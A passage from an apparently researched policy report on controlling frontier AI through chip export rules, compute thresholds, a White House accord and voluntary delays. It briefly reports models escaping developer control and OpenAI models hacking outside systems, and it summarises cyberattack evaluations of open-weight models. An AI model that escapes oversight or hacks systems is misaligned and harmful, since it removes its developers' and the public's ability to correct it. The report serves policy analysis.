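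It may be too early to judge the controls, because no version of the policy has lasted long enough to test. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), from IST, an American institute that studies technology and security, noted in February that Washington was sending mixed signals about what it wanted by reopening H200 sales while Congress considered limits on cloud access. Chinese buyers had nearly a year of H800s, then H20s, then a ban, then H20s again and the prospect of H200s. Throughout, they could rent better chips abroad. Developers may wait if they expect the rules to loosen and will stockpile if they expect them to tighten, so each reversal also distorts the evidence about the previous rule's effects.

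A government that relies on chips to steer AI has to be able to keep its rules consistent, so the reversals don't excuse the policy. For four years, the United States has restricted chips only partially, with large gaps. These restrictions probably reduced China's computing power considerably, and the quality of its models much less. Strict and stable restrictions might do more, but they would also give Chinese companies an even stronger reason to buy from Huawei.

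BIS can write a rule that applies worldwide and put it into force within days. But it took a year to deal with the H800 and four years to deal with rented chips. The delays had more to do with legal authority, rival departments and a president who wanted to trade with China than with fixed investment in chip factories.

### Denying chips to a rival and making AI safer

Slowing China would not by itself show that the controls had made AI safer. The rules select companies by where they are headquartered, so a careful developer in Beijing may never get the licence that a careless one in California doesn't need. According to Epoch AI's figures, most of the world's AI computing power belongs to companies that the controls were never meant to restrain.

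Whether chip controls improve safety depends on which danger a government wants to prevent. The November rule's stated aim is to keep hostile states from using AI to design weapons, spy on computer networks and spread disinformation. Denying those states chips is a safety measure of a kind, because the danger comes from the user. It does nothing about a model that escapes its developer's control, which could happen in any country that trains models.

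Some supporters argue that the controls help indirectly, because American developers who are well ahead can slow down and test their models before release. That works only if they use their lead this way, and the export rules don't require them to. As described earlier, Carlsmith argues that each side has more reason to hold back when it is confident that the other is holding back too. A policy that China regards as an attempt to keep it behind makes that confidence harder to build.

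The controls have made international cooperation on AI safety harder, but not impossible. The Cairo Review's essay goes further and argues that they have prevented any international agreement on it. The essay describes how people who first saw computing power as a way to prevent misuse by anyone came to focus on a single country. But in February 2025, more than two years into the controls, China launched its own network of AI safety organisations at a summit in Paris, and Western researchers met them there.

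To enforce the November rule, data centres have to know who their large customers are, and officials have to decide how much computing power is too much. Supervising dangerous training runs would need the same records and skills. Under the January rule, BIS also attaches detailed conditions to licences, which so far protect American buyers' supplies and keep chips from unauthorised users. The rule does not require buyers to test their models for dangerous abilities or protect them from theft, but BIS could add such conditions.

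## What rules and company decisions have changed in frontier training

American export controls restrict who may buy advanced chips, but they don't limit what American companies train on the chips they own. To influence what those companies build, a government needs rules on training itself, or companies willing to restrain themselves. Both now exist in some form. They have made frontier training more visible, but have had much less effect on what companies build.

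### Who can train at the frontier, and at what cost

The number of frontier developers depends on how far a company can trail the best and still count. A lawsuit filed in November 2026, described below, names five American developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Five is the low end of Ball and Ramakrishnan's range of five to ten. Akimitsu's index for 2025 was equivalent to 20 equal developers, but it used a looser definition and included Chinese organisations.

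ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the American frontier companies are usually a few months apart at most and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six months to a year. A rule that bound only the current leader would therefore soon fail to cover the most advanced models.

Developers seldom publish the cost of a training run. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and cost about $490 million to train. Its researchers had earlier found that the cost of leading runs rose about 2.4-fold a year from 2016. Extrapolating that trend gives a cost of about $1.7 billion for a comparable run in December 2026. The final run is also a small part of the total cost. By another Epoch AI estimate, most of the computing power OpenAI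 used for research in 2024 went to experiments and other work that never became a released model.

### What the compute-linked laws require

Three laws use training compute to decide which developers they cover. None of them makes a developer get permission before it starts a run.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to giving a regulator real power over a model. Its duties for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP have applied since August 2025. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold. Companies plan their computing power in advance, so the Commission can receive this notice during training. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the developer to reduce a serious risk,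 or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Those powers protect the European market, but a developer that disagreed with the Commission could finish training and sell the model elsewhere. The code of practice that accompanies the Act goes a little further, since its signatories promise to continue developing a model only if they themselves judge its risks acceptable. Most leading American developers signed the safety chapter, but Meta refused.

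California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new model when they release it, and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

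SB 53 can affect training indirectly because it requires large developers to follow their own plans. If a company committed in its plan not to start a training run until its security reached a certain level, California could fine it for starting early. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than a thousandth of the $1.7 billion training run cost estimated above. The company could also change the plan, as long as it published the new version and its reasons.

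New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow SB 53 closely, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The legislature first passed a version that would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that ban. Even the original version would not have restricted training.

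These laws may still change how developers behave, since a company that must describe its safeguards publicly may improve them first. A record of incidents would also help legislatures write stricter rules later. Amodei, whose company supported SB 53, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency and keeping options open are no longer enough.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official name for AI). The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). President Trump called it "morally binding". The accord mentions future laws only vaguely, and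 the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

The accord got its first deadlines on 3 December. By the end of the month, each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that missing the deadline carries no penalty. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January.

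Six competitors agreed to common deadlines about nine weeks after signing, far faster than a legislature usually moves. Their commitments are modest. An auditor who found a model dangerous could tell the company's board, but the accord gives neither the auditor nor the government any legal power to stop the model's training.

The government may have intervened more forcefully earlier in the year. Parekh (2026), an analyst, writes in *'All Together Now' in AI* that the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June and then restricted access to OpenAI's. The American Action Forum reports limits on foreign access to Anthropic's models, which is consistent with part of this account. If Parekh is right, the government can act on a finished model within weeks, but the developer can still use the model internally and train the next one.

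### Anthropic's six-week delay

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. According to Parekh, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX backed the idea within a day.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted to protect the model's weights better and align the model more closely with what its developer and users intend. No particular incident prompted the decision, and he would extend the delay if progress by January was too slow. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to alignment and related projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

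Amodei called six weeks "substantial" in a race this close. Anthropic had been public for less than two weeks, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading can have many causes, but the rise is some evidence against the view that investors will punish any developer that slows down.

Outsiders had difficulty judging what the delay involved. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and was using its chips to refine the results, as it would have done anyway. Nothing in the announcement rules this out. The audits of computing power that Lifland has proposed would help by showing how Anthropic used its chips during those six weeks.

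### Why a delay at one company moves the frontier so little

The AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to estimate the effect of the six-week delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland reports that the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of its length, although he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

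Competition limits what any single company can achieve, because when companies are close together, a long delay at one of them mostly changes who is in front. Suppose the leader is 30 days ahead of its nearest rival and delays its next model by 42 days. The rival then reaches the same capability first, 30 days later than the leader would have. The other 12 days of delay put the leader behind without slowing anyone else.

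However, two to three days is far less than even a small lead would allow. Anthropic delayed pretraining, but its staff can still test new methods in smaller experiments and refine existing models, so the run that starts in January should benefit from what they learn in the meantime. If most research computing power goes to such work, as it did at OpenAI in 2024, postponing one large run does not affect most of the research.

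Amodei has also proposed a waiting period, during which a developer could not use a much more capable new model to help build its successors. He wants the law to set it at 60 to 90 days at first, and Anthropic will voluntarily try 14 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models separate self-improving AI from a critical level of capability, in which case the waits would add up to 84 days.

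The true effect of a waiting period could be smaller, because researchers would spend each wait working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026) make this point in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). A waiting period causes more delay than postponing a single training run because it applies to every new model.

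| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | 2 months (Lifland) |
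| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months (Lifland) |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 15% cap on compute for improving models | An intelligence explosion | 1 year (Larsen and Dean) |

The estimates are not independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, and Larsen and Dean work for the same organisation as Lifland. The model also forecasts how fast AI would improve itself under conditions that nobody has yet observed, and anyone who expects other obstacles to progress will doubt the exact figures. It is easier to believe the ranking, in which postponing one run has the least effect, restricting how developers use each new model has more, and limiting the computing power available for research has the most.

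Even a year is short compared with the delay the AI Futures Project proposed in July, which would postpone superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun letting outsiders observe their work. In October, Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, roughly the access its own employees have, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them. In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a defined piece of work, according to its *Our first phase of embedded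 assessments* (2026). The four groups publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This access has already given the public information that the compute-linked laws do not require companies to disclose. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI. Anthropic was therefore speeding up while its chief executive called for the industry to slow down.

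An evaluator inside a company may also learn of warnings that its managers would rather ignore. According to Basu, The New York Times reported in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An outsider with access to those warnings could have published them. But neither company has given evaluators the power to stop a training run, and evaluators keep their access only as long as the company consents.

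### Binding a handful of competitors

One conclusion these events support is that rules can quickly bind the few companies doing frontier training. Six of them met in September, and most of their leaders have said publicly that the industry should slow down. A rule for five to ten developers would not need the thousands of inspectors that a rule for every business using AI might.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines such a rule for the United States. Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Licensed bodies would test the models, and every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators. The government could block a release, or an internal training run, that posed an unacceptable risk. That power goes beyond anything in the three existing laws. Lifland supports it but warns that officials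 would have to make disputed judgements because the science of assessing these risks is still immature.

The less hopeful conclusion is that competition keeps voluntary restraint weak, and nobody has yet tested a binding alternative. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed by September, says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They say the technical and governance tools for slowing the whole frontier do not exist today, and they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them rather than asking their employers to stop.

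A company's good intentions can add to the pressure. Anthropic hopes to start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. Amodei accepts that this works best if Anthropic leads, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that other companies then race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Amodei, who is proposing the slowdown, runs the company that is currently winning.

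The record so far suggests that voluntary measures do little to steer frontier training. The accord has no penalties, and the largest sacrifice by any one company may have gained a few days. It is still unclear whether binding rules would work, because no government has tried to stop or reshape a frontier training run. That may change, since Democrats won back control of Congress in November and stress the need to regulate AI.

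A court might act first. On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued the five developers in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The nonprofits are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows courts to halt unlawful or unfair business practices. They argue that these practices include developing superintelligence and using AI to improve itself, and they quote the companies' own executives on the dangers. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) found no response from the companies and no ruling as of 13 November.

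The plaintiffs face a difficult case. Private parties can use this law only if they have lost money or property because of the practice. California's Supreme Court has accepted that an organisation can meet this test by spending its own resources to counter a threat to its mission, so the nonprofits may qualify. They would still have to persuade a judge that training a model is unlawful or unfair, even though no statute forbids it and it has not yet harmed anyone. If they succeeded, one order could bind five of the world's leading developers, though Chinese developers could carry on. This would not require a new law, much as Italy's regulator used existing data protection rules against ChatGPT.

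## How long control of chips and training can last

No government has yet tried to impose a binding limit on frontier training, and such a limit may no longer work if governments wait too long. It would work only while dangerous models need large clusters of chips, officials can find those clusters, nobody has already built a dangerous model, and voters and rival states accept the restriction. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett examines how each condition could fail.

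### Fifteen ways to lose control

Barnett describes fifteen pathways in four groups, and grades each by how hard it would be to undo.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | |
| Training thresholds | | Training spreads across many sites; limits on research fail | Algorithms keep improving; new methods appear, including longer inference |
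| Dangerous models | | | Someone trains one, releases one, or releases one that can run and copy itself without people |
| Political feasibility | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; nobody enforces the rules | Society comes to depend on AI; relations between states change | |

These grades are Barnett's own judgements. He gives reasons for many of them but no measurements, and he works for an institute that wants to halt frontier development. Some grades are hard to dispute, since nobody can recall a published model file or make researchers forget a better training method. Others are more doubtful. For example, company influence may be harder to reverse than he suggests, given the contracts and lobbying already described.

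Barnett also maps how the pathways affect one another, and by his account eight of the other fourteen could directly cause someone to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A "reversible" failure is therefore more serious than it sounds. A government that turns inspectors away can readmit them a year later, but a developer may have trained such a model in the meantime.

The hardware pathways are probably the easiest to observe. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, so two governments could locate most of it. But Barnett argues that enough untracked chips could defeat the regime even if they were a small share of the total. The 18% outside those two countries would be about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, based on the world total given earlier. Even the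 lowest estimate of chips smuggled into China is nearly ten times the 30,000 needed for the training run worked out earlier, though their owners would have to make them work together. Barnett thinks new chips are much easier to track than those already sold, because so few factories make them.

### How fast a training threshold wears out

A threshold in law is a fixed number of FLOP, while the compute needed for any given capability keeps falling. Suppose it falls by a factor of g each year. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^26 ÷ g^t after t years. It will need only 10^24 when g^t = 100, which gives:

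t = ln(100) ÷ ln(g)

The first number is the threshold in the California and New York laws, and the second is the ceiling in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. Their treaty would also let anyone keep 16 H100s outside monitored sites. At the useful speed assumed earlier, those chips could perform about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year, roughly 1/500 of 10^26. Replacing 100 with 500 in the formula gives the last column below.

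| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Years until 16 H100s could do it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 | 9.0 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security took four years to extend its export rules to rented chips. If the compute needed for a given capability fell 10-fold each year, it would fall 10,000-fold in that time.

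A regulator can keep lowering the threshold, but each cut brings more developers under the rule. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that uses the 3-fold rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. Monitoring therefore has to either expand or cover small clusters from the start.

The formula does not indicate which capabilities are dangerous. Governments would have 50% more time before 10^24 FLOP is enough if the first dangerous capability takes 10^27 FLOP rather than 10^26, and half as much time if it takes 10^25.

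### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60

The range of 3 to 60 comes from studies of different periods and different kinds of training. The lower figure is from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covered pre-training between 2012 and 2023. The higher one is from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), in which Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 and included post-training. For each level of capability, he found the models that had reached it with the least compute so far and drew a line through them over time. A weighted average of the slopes gave a 60-fold fall each year in the compute needed, while the median slope gave 16-fold. He forecast a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200.

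Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Its author, Anson Ho, also led the 2024 study and now thinks the evidence is "pretty shoddy". Developers often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks soon become too easy to measure progress over long periods. There are only a few models at each capability level, so one unusual model can greatly change the estimated trend. One trend line affected in this way implied a 30,000-fold yearly fall. *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026) cites an estimate of about 6-fold for modern models.

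In Epoch AI's data on individual models, the apparent saving in training compute depends heavily on which models are compared. Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored 147 on Epoch AI's capabilities index after about 5 × 10^26 FLOP of training. Less than seven months later, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 scored 148 with 5.8 × 10^24, or 86 times less. That comparison would put nearly all of the hundredfold fall within about half a year, but Epoch AI calls its compute figure for Grok 4 speculative and thinks the model was probably inefficient for its size. OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, scored 150 with perhaps 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Kimi K2.5 came close to that score with about 11 times less compute, which is still a large saving in under six months.

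The compute needed also might not keep falling as fast under a limit on training, because some improvements help far more in large runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. According to Epoch AI, the transformer's advantage grew from 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Much of the apparent progress from new ideas may therefore come from a few old ones that help more as developers use more compute.

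*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) attributes 2,700-fold of a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to changes that depend on scale. Other changes account for the remaining factor of about 2.6 over the whole period, or 9% a year. If governments stopped training runs from growing and only these other gains continued, a hundredfold improvement in efficiency would take about half a century.

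That is far too optimistic as a forecast. The experiments behind it went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, so the results for modern models are extrapolations over five orders of magnitude. They also leave out post-training and better data, which Epoch AI thinks explain much of the recent progress. Still, the argument gives governments a reason to expect a threshold to last longer if it actually stops training runs from growing. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) similarly argues that estimates of how much AI systems would achieve by doing AI research are probably too high for a world where compute isn't growing fast, because they come from years when it was.

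### More developers reach each level, while the largest move ahead

Cheaper training does not necessarily let small developers overtake large ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) distinguishes two effects. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model to a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model, so the developers with the largest budgets usually reach new capabilities first.

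A developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute can match the leader's present model in two years if the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls 10-fold a year. But Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that frontier training compute has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. If that continues, the leader will be using 25 times as much compute in two years as it does today, with methods at least as good as the smaller developer's.

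Pilz and colleagues assume for simplicity that budgets stay constant, but the largest budgets are growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A dollar has bought about 49% more chip performance each year since 2023, which helps everyone, but spending on Anthropic's scale increases the leaders' advantage.

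The two effects keep some controls useful for longer than the threshold calculation suggests. A duty to test and report new models can cover most dangerous capabilities when they first appear, even if it applies only to the few largest developers. Officials then have some time before many others can reproduce those capabilities. Meanwhile, the leading developers could use their better models for defence, for example to find software flaws before attackers do. The threshold would have to rise with the frontier to keep the number of developers manageable, but a rising threshold matters less if the main purpose is early warning.

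A lead is less useful where attack is easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. A lead also doesn't help much when extra performance stops being useful, because smaller developers then catch up. Some dangerous tools may never need much compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a millionth of the American threshold, and similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon.

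Both effects also weaken a limit meant to stop progress altogether. Developers who must stay below 10^24 FLOP can still train better models each year as methods improve. Barnett therefore thinks governments would probably also have to restrict some research to hold AI back for more than a few months. He observes that relatively few people can meaningfully advance the frontier, which would make a secret programme easier to notice. That advantage would disappear if AI systems could do the research themselves.

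### Training at many sites and longer inference

Compute limits also become harder to enforce if developers can train one model at several sites at once. This hardly matters for the largest companies, because each site in their networks would be enormous and inspectors could still find it. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), using Epoch AI's figures, puts the largest possible run at a single site of 1 to 5 gigawatts at between 10^28 and 3 × 10^29 FLOP. A network of data centres totalling 2 to 45 gigawatts could support runs of roughly 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP.

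The danger to controls is training spread across clusters too small for anyone to monitor. Barnett cites recent research by frontier companies and smaller groups, including a project whose participants jointly trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet in 2026. That model is much smaller than the leading ones, some of which have around a trillion parameters, but it shows that the method works at a substantial size. Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters or looking for suspicious data traffic, though either would make the controls more intrusive.

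Splitting a training run across small clusters does not reduce the total computing it needs. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 96 days still takes 30,000 H100s, or nearly 1,900 clusters of 16. But if better algorithms reduce the requirement to 10^24 FLOP, 19 clusters would be enough. This is why Barnett treats distributed training and algorithmic progress as each making the other a greater threat to control.

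Longer inference causes a different problem, because developers can improve a model's answers without a larger training run. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws based on training compute would miss such gains. The European threshold, for example, counts training compute, so it may not capture what a model can do when it reasons for hours. Caputo also reported signs that making pre-training larger was bringing smaller returns.

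The evidence since then supports the warning more than the forecast. The top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* also lists an analysis concluding that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Yet frontier training compute has kept growing about 5-fold a year over the long run, according to Epoch AI, so inference has added to training as a source of progress rather than replacing it.

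Regulators may still be able to control models that become dangerous only when they run for a very long time on thousands of chips. Only large clusters can run them that way, and Barnett points out that governments would already be monitoring those clusters. This control weakens as inference gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributed about 3-fold a year to better algorithms alone.

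### How soon other developers catch up

Developers can also use less compute by training on a stronger model's outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that this reduces the compute needed several-fold, though probably less than 10-fold across a broad range of tasks. Researchers have trained smaller models on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. On a test of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a smaller model with 32 billion parameters scored 62%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 34%.

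Copying a better model mainly helps followers catch up with the leader. This complicates the threshold calculation, because part of the measured fall in compute depends on someone else having already trained the better model. If a rule kept that model from existing, followers would have nothing to copy. However, some studies that try to exclude such copying still find rapid progress, so copying can't be the whole explanation.

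The lag between open-weight models and the leading models shows how quickly capabilities spread. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open-weight model's estimated score had to be strictly higher than the leading model's.

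Other groups measured particular abilities or models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested skill at cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as did Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, measured a wider range of abilities. In December, Raschka (2026) counted the days between a leading model's score and the first open-weight model to reach it in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*.

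| Source | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General | 177 days |

A single impressive result can give a misleading picture of the gap between American and Chinese AI. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that an assumed American lead of six to twelve months might have collapsed. But in later government tests, reported in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for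 the best American models. In another test, the best models gained full control of the target program in an average of 20 out of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did.

Published benchmarks may overstate how capable open-weight models are, because developers can tune models to the tests. *How far behind are open models* found that open models lag closed ones by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers of closed models also hold back some of their best models, so the true gap may be even wider.

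Even an eight-month lag is shorter than the multi-year periods in the threshold table, so a rule that applied only to the leading American companies would stop controlling a capability well before home users could train it themselves. But the developers who catch up this fast are also large. Kimi K2.5 took nearly six times the compute that the draft treaty would allow anyone to use, so a rule that also bound Chinese developers could have stopped it.

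No rule on chips or training works once a model's weights are public. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that, as of August 2025, models small enough to run on a home graphics card were matching frontier performance within a year. A later entry reports that GLM-5.3 turned fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

### How dependence on applications affects control of chips

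A limit on training can also fail because people no longer want it. As businesses, armies and households rely more on AI, what they would lose immediately by restricting it becomes easier to see than the risk the limit is meant to prevent. Barnett adds that investors are paying for data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving. In his map of the pathways, dependence on AI strengthens AI companies' political influence, which in turn deepens the dependence.

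Governments that lose control of applications may not be able to fall back on controlling chips. The people who use those applications are also voters, employers and pension savers. If they believe a rule on chip factories threatens their software, they may oppose it as strongly as a ban on the software itself. Regulating chips could then become politically impossible, even while the chip supply chain remained as concentrated as ever.

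Dependence on AI is probably not very deep yet, since only about a fifth of American businesses were using it in early 2026, and most of those used it in just a few functions. Wider use also doesn't always increase support for AI, because people who lose their jobs to it or are harmed by its misuse may want stricter limits.

Barnett's answer is to let people keep running the models they already have, which should work well for ordinary users. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Ending large training runs would free chips to meet that demand, much as Larsen and Dean's proposed cap would. The protests when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o also suggest that some users care more about keeping a familiar model than getting a better one.

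Exempting inference does much less for investors who paid for future models, and does not help the staff and suppliers who expected to build them. It also requires a reliable way to tell permitted inference from forbidden training. Barnett says present tools must advance beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by governments. Rival states that didn't trust these tools might insist on switching chips off altogether, and users would lose the services the exemption was meant to protect.

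Existing models may not stay exempt either, if they become good enough at AI research to count as dangerous under Barnett's definition. Epoch AI found signs that AI was speeding up work on OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. The share of working days on which contributors added code that would normally take very high effort rose from about 2% to 8% in the year to mid-2026. That is still a long way from automating AI research, but if a widely used model met the definition, governments would have to monitor or restrict inference on a product that millions of people relied on. Leaving existing models alone therefore disrupts least if governments act before that happens, while many businesses can still manage without AI.

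## Whether these controls reach harms from AI already in use

A limit on training affects the models developers release later but removes none that already exist. *The Closing Window* would exempt existing models, which makes a limit easier to accept but lets any harms those models do continue. A model can fall far short of being catastrophically dangerous and still help someone steal a pensioner's savings.

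A limit on chips reaches further than a limit on training, because models also need chips to run. With fewer chips, existing models could answer fewer questions and run fewer agents. But servers already in use last about six years, and Sastry and colleagues would exempt phones, laptops and game consoles from control. A chip rule would therefore affect total AI use only gradually, and would hardly affect someone who needs only one chip and already owns it.

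### Four harms from cause to victim

Controls on chips or training runs are least able to reach someone making abusive sexual images at home. Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, has been a free download since August 2022 and produces a picture in seconds on a home graphics card. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child abuse, reported more than 20,000 AI-generated images on one dark-web forum in one month. Its analysts assessed about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal. The charity warned that offenders could download everything they needed and then work offline, where nobody could detect them.

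Training the model took little compute by today's standards. Its developers reported 150,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips, each of which can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second. If the chips reached 30% of that speed, the sum is:

150,000 × 3,600 × 312 × 10^12 × 0.3 ≈ 5 × 10^22 FLOP

Training Stable Diffusion 1.5 took a two-thousandth of the computing power set as the threshold in the California and New York laws. It took a twentieth of the ceiling in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, which would still have required approval for a training run of this size. Under such a rule, a regulator could have asked for safeguards in 2022, but it is too late now. Runway took the model off the sharing site Hugging Face in August 2024, but copies remained available elsewhere. The remaining options are to prosecute people who make harmful images with it and to stop the images from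 spreading. America's Take It Down Act of 2025, for example, gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image, real or generated, after a valid request from the victim.

A companion chatbot reaches a teenager through a company's app, which sends each message to a model on a server and returns the reply. One conversation uses so little of the server's time that a chip shortage would more likely push the company towards a smaller model than close the service. A limit on training would not help either. The boy in Florida whose mother sued Character.AI died in February 2024, after conversations with models far weaker than today's best.

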